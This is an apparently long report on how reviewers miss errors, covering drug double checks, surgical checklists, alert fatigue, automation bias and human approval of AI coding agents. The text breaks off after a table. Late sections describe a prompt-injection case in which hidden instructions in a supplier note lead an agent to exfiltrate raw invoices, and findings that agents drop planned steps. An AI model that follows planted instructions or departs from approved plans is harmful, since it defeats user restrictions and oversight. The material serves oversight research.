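This hospital would have done very well in an audit that counted second signatures, but it had 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without a complete one. These rates are very high because the study counted any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from wrong timing. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but with only 231 doses in the comparison group, the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. The study therefore rules out a large benefit from primed checks but not a modest one. It included only 36 independent checks, too few to draw much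 of a conclusion about them.

Double checks did seem to help where the policy left them optional. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses with optional checks, and those 416 had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest. Nearly all these checks were also primed. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked for checks more often, so nurses may have asked when they had a specific doubt for a colleague to settle. Or the nurses who asked may have been being more careful anyway.

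People can also complete the easy steps of a check but skip the most important one. Koyama and colleagues report that when observers watched nurses double-check 2,000 doses at a British children's hospital, compliance was at least 90% for 11 of the 15 steps but only 30% for the dose calculation. A second nurse who skips the calculation can confirm that the syringe holds the amount the first nurse intended, but won't notice if that amount is wrong.

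Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025), in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, looked more closely at what staff do during a double check. At Lausanne University Hospital, 86 pairs of nurses, healthcare assistants or doctors prepared morphine for a mannequin in a room with planted errors. Their department requires an independent double check for opioids. The researchers scored seven parts of it: checking the patient, drug, dose, route and time, looking at the original prescription and drug, and speaking aloud. The median pair did one of the seven.

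The pairs also tended to check the wrong thing. They most often checked the dose (48% of pairs), although 95% had drawn up the right volume. The patient's wristband didn't match the record, but only 24% of pairs checked identity during the double check. 60% noticed the mismatch, so most of them must have spotted it at some other point in the preparation. Only 55% noticed the patient's documented opioid allergy. This was a training exercise, and some of the doctors may seldom give drugs themselves, but doctors and nurses didn't differ significantly in how well they double-checked.

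Nurses often have practical reasons for cutting the check short. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* and found that common obstacles were interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and having no colleague free to help. Some nurses skipped the check when they judged the risk to be low. In some hospitals, compliance improved with training combined with visual reminders and co-signing tools, or with barcode systems that track whether nurses follow the procedure. But Zhao and colleagues warn that many studies measure compliance by whether a second check was documented, which doesn't show whether it was independent. A hospital could therefore improve its measured compliance by collecting more signatures, even if the nurses signing still don't redo the calculations.

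In extreme cases, the second nurse signs without looking at the drug. Eze, Marufu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, summarise observations of 223 antibiotic infusions in three South African intensive care units. Nurses took the label away from the bedside to colleagues, who signed it without checking the vial, the chart or the patient's identity. A colleague who sees only the label could catch a spelling mistake on it, but not a wrong drug in the bag.

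### Does a proper second check work better?

*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) randomised 43 pairs of nurses to a single or a double check in a simulated emergency. The simulation included two planted errors, a vial of the wrong drug and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight.

| Planted error | Caught with a single check | Caught with a double check |
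|---|---|---|
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% |
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% |

The second nurse helped catch both errors, though with so few pairs the difference for the dose error could be due to chance. The double-check group also gave insulin while the other group gave a sedative, and insulin may have made the nurses warier. Pairs who checked independently caught each error more often than pairs who primed each other.

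The double check worked far better at catching wrong vials than wrong doses, and Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020) offer a likely reason. They define a check as a comparison between two sources of information, such as a prescription and a label. Comparing the wrong vial with the order reveals a mismatch. But when the order itself is wrong, the label can still match it, and a nurse will notice the problem only by asking whether the dose makes sense for the patient. Pfeiffer and colleagues treat that as a separate task that requires critical thinking, although hospitals often call both tasks double-checking.

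A larger simulation, published in March 2026, specifically tested independent double checks. Eighty-two nurses at two children's hospitals gave drugs with single checks and with double checks, in random order, with 640 chances to catch a planted error. Single checks caught 66% of the errors and independent double checks caught 78%. If two nurses had each caught 66% and missed errors independently of each other, they would have caught about 89% together, so the second nurse added roughly half the expected improvement.

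The whole benefit came from experienced nurses:

| Nurses' experience | Single check | Independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| Under five years | 73% | 67% |
| Five years or more | 63% | 83% |

The small drop among the less experienced nurses could be due to chance. But they caught clearly fewer errors as the first of two checkers than when checking alone, which suggests they relied on the colleague who came next. The independent check took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs.

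These catch rates are well below the 95% that ISMP cites in favour of independent checks. That figure comes from a test in which researchers planted errors in medication carts and sample pharmacy orders for second checkers to find. Someone checking finished orders in a pharmacy can lay the product next to the order, usually with fewer interruptions than at a bedside. A pharmacy catch rate may therefore be a poor guide to how many errors a nurse would catch when checking a syringe while the patient waits.

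Whether a second check works also depends on the type of error. ISMP Canada distinguishes slips that arise in one person's mind, such as a miscalculation, from errors caused by the task or the packaging, such as a badly displayed decimal point. A second person is unlikely to repeat the first person's slip but may well misread the same label. This is the problem of hard errors from the discussion of marginal catch, and it limits even a truly independent check, whereas a clearer label would help both nurses.

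The instructions for a second check can greatly affect how many errors it catches, even when the sign-off is the same. In a simulation that ISMP describes, nurses doing the second check caught 80% of wrong-patient errors when their checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identifiers, and 15% when it didn't.

*Cross-checking to reduce adverse events resulting from medical errors* (Freund, Rousseau and colleagues, 2015) describes a planned trial in emergency departments, where a single doctor often manages a patient's whole visit. During the test periods, doctors met regularly to present their patients to each other. Adverse events, including near misses, occurred in 6.4% of patients with these meetings and 10.7% without, according to results published in 2018. Most of the clear improvement was in near misses, and the fall in serious preventable events could have been chance. Still,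 explaining a case aloud gives a colleague something to question, which a request for a signature does not.

### Dropping the second signature

Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024), in *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, describe something close to an experiment in removing double checks. Their 24-bed children's unit had run four projects to improve compliance with the checks, but medication incidents had not fallen. The unit then stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs, though nurses could still ask a colleague to check.

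Double-checking drug doses was not associated with fewer reported incidents, shorter stays or fewer deaths across 37,968 doses over 40 months, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don’t Do It Again* (2024). A double check took 9.7 minutes on average, compared with 1.9 minutes for a single check. Much of the extra time was spent finding a second nurse, which took two to 32 minutes. Meanwhile, the first nurse's computer stayed locked and the patient waited for the drug, so double-checking may have created new risks.

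This before–after comparison relies on reported incidents, so it could easily miss a modest rise in errors. Deaths and length of stay depend on so many other things that such a rise would barely change them. The finding is still plausible, because other checks had taken over much of the second nurse's work. Patient Safety Solutions notes that computers now do most of the dose calculations and that barcode scanning compares the drug and the patient with the order. A second nurse who repeats those comparisons will catch few additional errors.

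Neither barcode scanning nor a second nurse's comparison of the dose with the order helps if the order is wrong. Patient Safety Solutions describes a doctor who ordered 100 units of insulin instead of 10. The nurse scanned the drug and the wristband, and the computer confirmed that everything matched. The nurse began to doubt the dose only after giving the injection, then tested the patient's blood sugar and treated the overdose. A second nurse who compared the syringe with the order would have approved the dose too.

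ISMP recommends using independent checks sparingly, and only for things no other step verifies. In its example, the prescriber, the electronic record, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists have already checked a cancer patient's body surface area, which determines the dose, but nobody has verified that the chemotherapy is meant for that day of the treatment cycle. Having the nurse check the day instead of the body surface area would take no extra work and could catch errors that currently reach the patient.

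Nurses may resist such changes. In *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018) surveyed 274 nurses at three Swiss hospitals. Of these, 92% thought the added safety justified the resources, even though 28% called the double check a superficial routine and 45% said that two people sometimes make the same mistake. They also disagreed about its purpose: 51% agreed that it was mainly for catching prescribing errors and 61% that it was mainly for preventing preparation errors, with some agreeing to both. Those two purposes call for different checks. In Konwinski's unit, the share of nurses in favour of single checks rose from 59% to 94% after they had tried them.

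### A checklist in the operating theatre

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist requires more than a signature. The team stops three times: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. One person reads out the items and the others confirm them, such as who the patient is, where the surgeon will cut, whether the patient has had antibiotics and whether all the sponges are accounted for. An item can expose a mistake or remind the team of a step while there is still time to act.

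In 2009 Haynes, Weiser and colleagues reported the results of introducing a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in rich and poor countries. In 2010 Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report how often they used such a checklist, and Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues later compared the three months before and after each of 101 hospitals introduced one.

| | Operations before / after | Deaths before → after | Complications before → after |
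|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | 3,733 / 3,955 | 1.5% → 0.8% | 11.0% → 7.0% |
| Ontario | 109,341 / 106,370 | 0.71% → 0.65% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the studies' results, because the Ontario study included more than 200,000 operations, easily enough to detect a halving of deaths. Its results are compatible with a fall of up to about 20% in the odds of death.

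Better care before the checklist probably explains part of the difference. In the eight hospitals, the share of patients who received all six of the basic safety measures that the researchers tracked rose from only 34% to 57% after the checklist was introduced. Ontario's patients were already about half as likely to die before the checklist, because of better care, less dangerous operations or both. Where teams already do most of the steps on a checklist, there are fewer omissions for it to catch.

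Weak uptake is another likely cause. Ontario's hospitals reported nearly universal use, but a ticked form doesn't show that the team stopped and listened, just as the second signatures in Sydney didn't show that nurses had checked independently. A study at a Dutch university hospital by van Klei and colleagues fits this explanation. The odds of death for patients whose checklist was fully completed were less than half those for patients treated before the checklist was introduced, while patients with a partly completed one did no better than before. This comparison overstates the effect, though, because teams are most likely to leave a checklist unfinished in an emergency, when patients are also most likely to die.

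Study design may account for some of the difference too. The eight hospitals had volunteered, they knew that researchers were measuring their results, and they had no comparison group. Haugen and colleagues had a comparison group in Norway, because they introduced the checklist to different surgical specialties at two hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could have been chance. The fall in complications makes it hard to dismiss the 2009 result as a product of its design. A checklist can evidently prevent complications when teams are trained to use it, but Ontario's experience suggests requiring hospitals to report its use doesn't achieve much by itself.

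### Comparing every value in a clinical trial

In drug trials, staff at each hospital or clinic copy information from patients' medical records into the trial's database. The sponsor then sends monitors to compare the entries with the original records, a procedure called source data verification. For many years, monitors commonly checked every value. This is about as thorough as a sign-off can be, and the monitor has to look at both the record and the entry before approving it.

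Sheetz and colleagues examined 1,168 trials in 2014 to see how much source data verification changed the data. Staff had corrected 3.7% of the values after first entering them, for any reason, and source data verification accounted for changes to 1.1% of all values. At that rate, a monitor who checks 1,000 values against the source records will change about 11. This shows how much work each correction takes, but not what share of errors monitors catch. Many of the corrections will hardly matter, because a mistyped height seldom affects whether a drug appears to work, and random copying errors tend to affect both treatment groups equally.

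The comparison also catches only differences between the database and the record. If a nurse misreads a patient's blood pressure and writes down the wrong number, the database will match the record and the monitor will approve it. The monitor will also miss a patient who should never have joined the trial, unless they check whether the record meets the entry criteria.

A German-led study called ADAMON tested whether lighter monitoring misses serious problems more often. Brosteanu and colleagues randomised the sites of 11 non-commercial trials to either extensive monitoring visits or lighter monitoring adapted to each trial's risks. The adapted monitoring concentrated on matters such as patients' consent and the main outcome. Auditors later looked for serious violations in consent, patient selection, treatment, measurement of outcomes and reporting of side effects. Lighter monitoring did no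 worse, within a margin set in advance, although extensive monitoring took more than twice as many visits per patient.

ADAMON shows that the extra comparisons added little to what a selective check had already found. It doesn't show that a trial can do without monitoring, because both groups had it. This is much better evidence than the 1.1% figure because the auditors looked for violations themselves instead of counting the monitors' corrections.

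### Ten thousand affidavits a month

In a well-documented case, employees of US mortgage companies signed court documents without reading them. In many states, a company that wants to repossess a home must give the court an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee confirms the facts of the loan from personal knowledge. A GMAC Mortgage employee testified in 2009 and 2010 that he signed up to 10,000 foreclosure documents a month (about one a minute, at eight hours a day) without the personal knowledge that the affidavits claimed.

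After the testimony became public, the company suspended evictions in 23 states. Similar practices came to light at other firms, and in 2012 five large mortgage companies agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion over these and other abuses. It isn't clear from this how many of the affidavits were wrong, and most of the borrowers may well have owed the money. But if an affidavit named the wrong amount or the wrong lender, a signer with a minute for each had almost no chance of noticing, and the court couldn't tell from the signature that anything was wrong.

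### What the signer has to do

A sign-off can catch an error only if the signer has to do something whose result would differ if the error were present. Across these cases, whether the signer had to do this predicts the results better than whether a signature was required or how many people signed.

| Sign-off | What the signer does first | Errors this can reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primed second check of a drug | Looks at a prepared dose after hearing what it is | Obvious mismatches | No clear reduction in errors where required |
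| Independent second check | Repeats the check alone | Slips by the first nurse; a wrong order only if the nurse questions it | 78% of planted errors caught, against 66% with one nurse |
| Surgical checklist | Stops with the team and confirms each item aloud | Missed steps, wrong patient or site | Fewer complications in eight hospitals and in Norway; no clear change in Ontario |
| Full check of trial data | Compares each entry with the medical record | Copying errors, but not errors in the record | 1.1% of values changed; lighter monitoring did no worse in ADAMON |
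| Mortgage affidavit | Signs | Almost none | Catch rate unknown |

Anyone designing a sign-off can test it before collecting data by taking a past error and asking which required steps would have given a different result because of it. With the insulin order of 100 units, looking up the patient's usual dose would have given a different result, but comparing the syringe with the order would not.

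## Why do reviewers miss errors, and what helps them catch more?

Reviewers who carry out every required step still miss errors that those steps could have revealed. Errors may be so rare that reviewers stop expecting them, or most warnings may be false. A machine may have already suggested an answer, a colleague may be checking the same item, or the screen may leave out a fact the reviewer needs. These causes call for different remedies, and several that sound sensible have failed in tests.

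### Rare errors

Only about three in 1,000 screening mammograms show cancer. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether this rarity causes misses. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer to only about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing they were in a study.

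| | Cancers missed | Healthy mammograms flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Test session, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

The 15 cancers missed during normal work were visible, since at least one of the six radiologists in the test session found each of them, and all six found seven of them. The comparison is imperfect because one reading took place in a clinic and the other in a laboratory. But radiologists presumably take more care over what seem to be real patients, which should have narrowed the gap.

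Radiologists also flagged fewer healthy mammograms during normal work, although that difference could be due to chance. It fits a pattern found in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets are rare, people become much less willing to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from everything else hardly changes. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in willingness, so the true average is probably lower.

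A shift like this can greatly reduce the catch rate. A reviewer with a *d′* of 2 who leans neither way when in doubt catches 84% of errors and rejects 16% of sound items. If the same reviewer demands one unit more evidence before rejecting an item, the catch rate drops to 50% and the false rejection rate to about 2%. Among 1,000 items with 10 errors, the reviewer then misses three or four more errors but rejects about 135 fewer sound items. The change is worthwhile unless a missed error is more than about 40 times as bad as a false rejection, as it may well be in cancer screening.

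Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people who searched for rare or common targets. If mind wandering is the main reason people miss rare targets, breaks and shorter sessions might help more than changing what reviewers expect to find.

Attempts to make people search more thoroughly have mostly failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes studies that used eye trackers to show people which parts of an image they had not looked at, made them wait before answering, or showed them each display one half at a time. People still missed targets more often when they were rare. Filming people improved detection overall but didn't eliminate this difference.

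Making errors more common for a while works better. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in the laboratory. Only an occasional burst of frequent targets, with feedback after each answer, raised detection, and it also raised false alarms. Airport screeners seem to benefit too. In an experiment described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, screeners checked five sets of X-rays, of which only the fourth contained many weapons. They did better on that set and on the fifth, when weapons were rare again.

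Becker and colleagues tested whether the extra targets have to come in a burst to help. They asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback helped the students find more of the ordinary targets, whether the extra displays came together or were scattered through the session. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a later experiment with 32 people, scattered targets raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%.

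That later experiment also tracked eye movements. People looked first at shapes that resembled the target they had been seeing most often, but they did not look at more of the display. This helps explain why, when people searched for both T and O but the extra displays contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. A hospital that plants only wrong doses therefore shouldn't expect its reviewers to get better at spotting wrong patients.

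Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards caution in studies where people were told after every item whether they had been right. When errors are rare, reviewers who get this feedback are nearly always told that there was nothing to find. Telling them how they did on planted errors may be better than confirming every sound item they pass.

False feedback, such as telling people that they missed targets that were never there, can make them more willing to report a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports a benefit from it, but Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer. An employer who lied to reviewers would also lose their trust once they found out.

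Planting errors for reviewers to find is not clearly better than adding a second reviewer. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

### Too many false alarms

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software may warn about an allergy, an interaction or an unsafe dose. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. A review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts.

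An override rate is as ambiguous as an approval rate, because overriding a useless alert is the right thing to do. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors therefore went back to the records and judged whether each override was appropriate. Their verdicts varied enormously:

| Alert | Overrides judged appropriate, lowest and highest study |
|---|---|
| Allergy | 63–100% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 0–95% |
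| Kidney function | 27–88% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 14–57% |

Some alerts are almost always irrelevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* examined 382 cases involving 20 medication alerts that doctors often override, and found only 28 clinically relevant, or about 13 irrelevant alerts for each relevant one. The researchers chose alerts they expected to be poor, so others in the same system may have been more useful.

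Doctors also dismiss alerts that are mostly right. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined alerts about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with weak kidneys. Doctors overrode 78% of 4,120 alerts, and only 29% of the 289 overrides that the researchers reviewed were appropriate. Prescribers who had triggered more than 20 of these alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% for the rest. This is consistent with habituation, a decline in scrutiny after many similar items have turned out to be fine. But those prescribers may also have had different patients, and the study could not separate the two explanations.

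There is little evidence that showing reviewers fewer alerts helps them catch more errors. The primary care practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had already removed unimportant interaction alerts, but prescribers still overrode 60% of 24,849 alerts. The researchers sampled 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode the most alerts, and judged 32% of them inappropriate. Screening the alerts clearly didn't solve the problem, but without figures from before the screening, we can't tell whether it helped.

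However, cutting alerts would be worthwhile even if doctors then heeded only a slightly larger share of the important ones. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 alerts matter, and doctors heed 30 of those 100. If a hospital switches off 600 alerts, six of which matter, doctors need to heed 30 of the remaining 94 that matter, or 32% instead of 30%, to heed as many important alerts as before. They would also have 600 fewer interruptions.

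Poly and colleagues suggest starting with alerts about allergies, duplicate drugs and drugs outside the hospital's standard list, because a large share of doctors' overrides of these alerts were appropriate. A hospital could test the idea by switching off the least useful alerts for a random half of its doctors, then comparing how often each half heeds the kidney function alerts that both still see.

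### Wrong suggestions from a machine

An alert interrupts a decision the doctor has already made. Other software offers an answer first, and the reviewer decides whether to accept it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such an answer instead of looking for evidence oneself.

Dratsch and colleagues measured it in an experiment with 27 radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this experiment the clearest estimate available. The radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion. Each mammogram had a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

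| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The drop somewhat overstates the harm, because correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the middle column. But a system that is wrong 30% of the time gives its users plenty of reasons to doubt it, and radiologists working with a more accurate system might be even less alert to its rare mistakes.

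A newer study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, measured the harm more directly by having nine readers assess the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only seven with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

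Experience therefore seems to protect people, but the two studies differ on how much. The aneurysm study is small, with apparently only three readers at each level. It also tested false alarms, whereas at most checkpoints the greater worry is that the machine will miss a fault.

A machine's wrong answer can still mislead reviewers who commit to their own answer first, which is a commonly proposed safeguard. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants interpreted each image and could change their answer after seeing the AI's feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points. Incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students.

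These losses are much smaller than the drops in the mammography experiment, but the tasks were different. The figures also come from the same people before and after the feedback, so they can't show whether committing to an answer first protects reviewers. That would require a comparison with reviewers who saw the AI's answer straight away. However, Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they rely on an AI, can reduce overreliance.

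AI feedback raised the students' accuracy by 4.4 points overall but lowered it by 3.4 points on images that showed disease. Reviewers at a checkpoint could likewise become more accurate overall while catching fewer errors.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's has one sure benefit, which is a record of the reviewer's unaided judgement. If a doctor writes down the right dose and the AI then proposes a wrong one, the hospital can see the doctor's original answer and whether the doctor abandoned it, whereas an ordinary approval button would record only the approval.

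### Somebody else is checking too

People may also try less hard when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested whether this cancels the benefit of a second checker. Participants searched 320 blurred images for a letter E, which appeared in only one image in ten. They sharpened each image bit by bit with the mouse, so the software could record how much they inspected and for how long.

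In the first experiment, 20 people worked alone and 40 believed they were the first or second member of a pair. Neither member saw the other's results. People in pairs tried as hard as those working alone. Together, a pair found 70.9% of the targets, compared with 39.8% for one person working alone. Two people searching independently would be expected to find about 64%, slightly less than the pairs found. Pairs also raised more false alarms, though only three per 320 images.

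In the second experiment, the second checker saw marks supposedly made by the first, as in a primed double check. A script actually made the marks, catching every target until the last quarter of the session and then missing them all. Second checkers spent 7.0 seconds on each image, less than first checkers (8.9 seconds) but not significantly less than people working alone (7.6 seconds). In the last quarter, second checkers found 34% of the targets and people working alone found 36%. The first and second checkers combined again found more targets than people working alone, with 67%.

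Knowing that a reliable colleague had already looked did little harm to second checkers' performance in this experiment. But the script never marked a harmless letter as a target, so the experiment couldn't show whether second checkers would accept such a mistake from a colleague.

Loafing can be much worse when people have other work to do. Cymek describes earlier experiments in a simulated chemical plant, where participants had several tasks to do at once. Second checkers who could see a reliable partner's results put in substantially less effort. In another experiment, two people monitored the same automated system at the same time, and each checked so much less that the pair did not check significantly more than one person alone. In two aviation studies, pairs caught no more autopilot failures than individuals.

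Adding a checker could in principle lower the total number of errors caught, but each person would have to check much less carefully. If one person working alone catches 80% of errors, two people whose misses are independent catch fewer between them only if each catches less than 55%. If one person catches 40%, each member of the pair would have to drop below about 23%. A smaller drop is enough if the two tend to miss the same errors, but none of the studies that Cymek describes found that a pair caught fewer errors than one person. The nearest case is the simulation of independent double checks, where less experienced nurses did slightly worse with two checkers, perhaps by chance.

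The more realistic danger is that two checkers will catch no more errors than one. Cymek suggests giving checkers feedback and making each accountable for the result, but did not test either remedy. Keeping the second checker blind prevented loafing in the chemical plant experiments, but made little difference to the number of targets found in the letter search.

### Evidence that the reviewer never sees

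A reviewer can be alert, unbiased and solely responsible, and still approve a harmful action because nothing on the screen shows the harm. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an AI agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a careful reviewer would find nothing wrong with the request.

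Hossain and colleagues tested how much the approval screen matters by giving each of 80 volunteers one of four screens, with 20 people per screen. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Screen | What it shows | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
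| Exact action | Also the precise details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Full log | Also the user's original instructions and every earlier step, in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| Summary of consequences | The same facts as the log, arranged around what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

In the invoice example, the last screen shows the user's restriction word for word, with a statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The statement links to the steps that support it. The reviewer still has to judge whether the action breaks the restriction.

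Reviewers' ability to tell unsafe requests from sound ones, measured by *d′*, rose from about 1.3 with the conventional prompt to 1.8 with the summary. Greater suspicion therefore doesn't fully explain the effect of the fuller screens, although approvals of sound requests also fell.

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Only the last step compares two layouts of the same facts, the log and the summary, and its benefit is uncertain. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the summary than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, which includes zero. The summary gave no advantage when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, as people approved seven of 30 such requests with either screen.

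Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, far more than in normal work. If 10 in 1,000 were unsafe and reviewers' rejection rates stayed the same, replacing the conventional prompt with the summary would help them stop about three more unsafe requests. They would also reject about 58 more sound ones and spend nearly five more hours reading. Their rejection rates would probably change, though, because people who rarely see unsafe requests tend to demand more evidence before rejecting one. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

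The summary also has to be accurate. Every summary in the study was, but in a separate test the software behind them failed to flag 13 of 120 violations, including six where it reported that it lacked the evidence to decide. A confident summary that omits the harm may leave a reviewer worse off than no summary, for the same reason that wrong suggestions mislead radiologists. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing this by showing people deliberately wrong summaries.

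Clearer displays can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested a display that helped people find errors faster but did not improve their accuracy. In that test of 12 people, participants who missed an error were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right if they had used the new display. In the same research, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Of three earlier designs, the flowchart gave the process the most prominence, and people found the fewest errors with it.

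In the approval-screen study, participants' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the summary of consequences than with the log. The two results may differ because of the displays, the tasks, or chance, since there were so few participants. Anyone introducing a new review screen should therefore plant some errors and count how many are caught.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

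This ranking puts controlled comparisons first, especially those that several studies support.

| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A second reviewer who works separately | Cymek's letter search and the simulation with nurses both found more errors caught | Costs a second person's time; more false alarms; mixed results in mammography |
| 2 | Planted errors with feedback | Several laboratory experiments, plus one with airport screeners | Helps only with the kinds of error planted |
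| 3 | Showing the missing facts | A large drop in unsafe approvals between the conventional prompt and the full log | One exploratory study, with half of the requests unsafe |
| 4 | Committing to an answer first | Buçinca and colleagues' finding on overreliance | The radiography figures don't compare it with seeing the AI's answer first |
| 5 | Arranging the facts around consequences | Fewer unsafe approvals than with the log | The interval includes no effect |
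| 6 | Cutting false alarms | Many alerts are irrelevant | No before–after comparison in the studies above |

In experiments, people forced to slow down or search more thoroughly still missed rare targets, so neither measure is on the list.

Showing reviewers the missing facts ranks third by strength of evidence, but it can still be the best remedy to try first. It took about 22 seconds per decision in the approval-screen study, while a second reviewer might need as long as the first. It is also the only remedy here that can help when the screen doesn't show the error, since a second person looking at the same prompt would see nothing wrong with report.csv either.

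## How often do people catch the errors of AI agents?

Users of AI agents may have to answer dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day, nearly all for harmless actions. In tests with ordinary approval prompts, people stopped 14% to 60% of the harmful or unrequested actions, depending on the study. One study of coding agents also ran an automatic reviewer on the same commands, so we can estimate how much a person adds to automatic review.

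### How an agent asks permission

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, reads files, edits code and runs commands on the user's computer. A language model proposes each action, and the program around it runs the action, blocks it or asks the user first. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six coding agents and found that three ask before changing a file in the user's project and three don't. In one example, Codex asks to run a short script that replaces a word in a file. The user can also tell Codex never to ask again about the editing command in that script, and that command can change any file.

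Claude Code's auto mode leaves most of these decisions to a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit the project without this check, because those actions change nothing or are easy to undo. The classifier checks all other actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to the user.

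People can also oversee an agent without approving single commands. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. What a person can catch depends on which of these things they approve:

| | A command | A plan | A pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the person decides | Just before the action | Before the work starts | After the work, before the team adopts the code |
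| What the person sees | One command, often without its effects | The intended steps | The changed lines and usually the agent's summary |
| What stays hidden | How the command fits with earlier steps | Whether the agent will follow the plan | Anything the agent did outside the code, such as deleting a file elsewhere |

Even a careful review of an agent's plan doesn't settle what the agent will do, because it may not follow the plan. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared plans with activity logs in 2,646 coding sessions and found that agents dropped an average of 28% of the planned steps. That isn't necessarily bad, since developers were no more likely to correct the code when the agent had strayed from its plan.

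### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

For the study it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the text of the prompt had changed. Anthropic also tested auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

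| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

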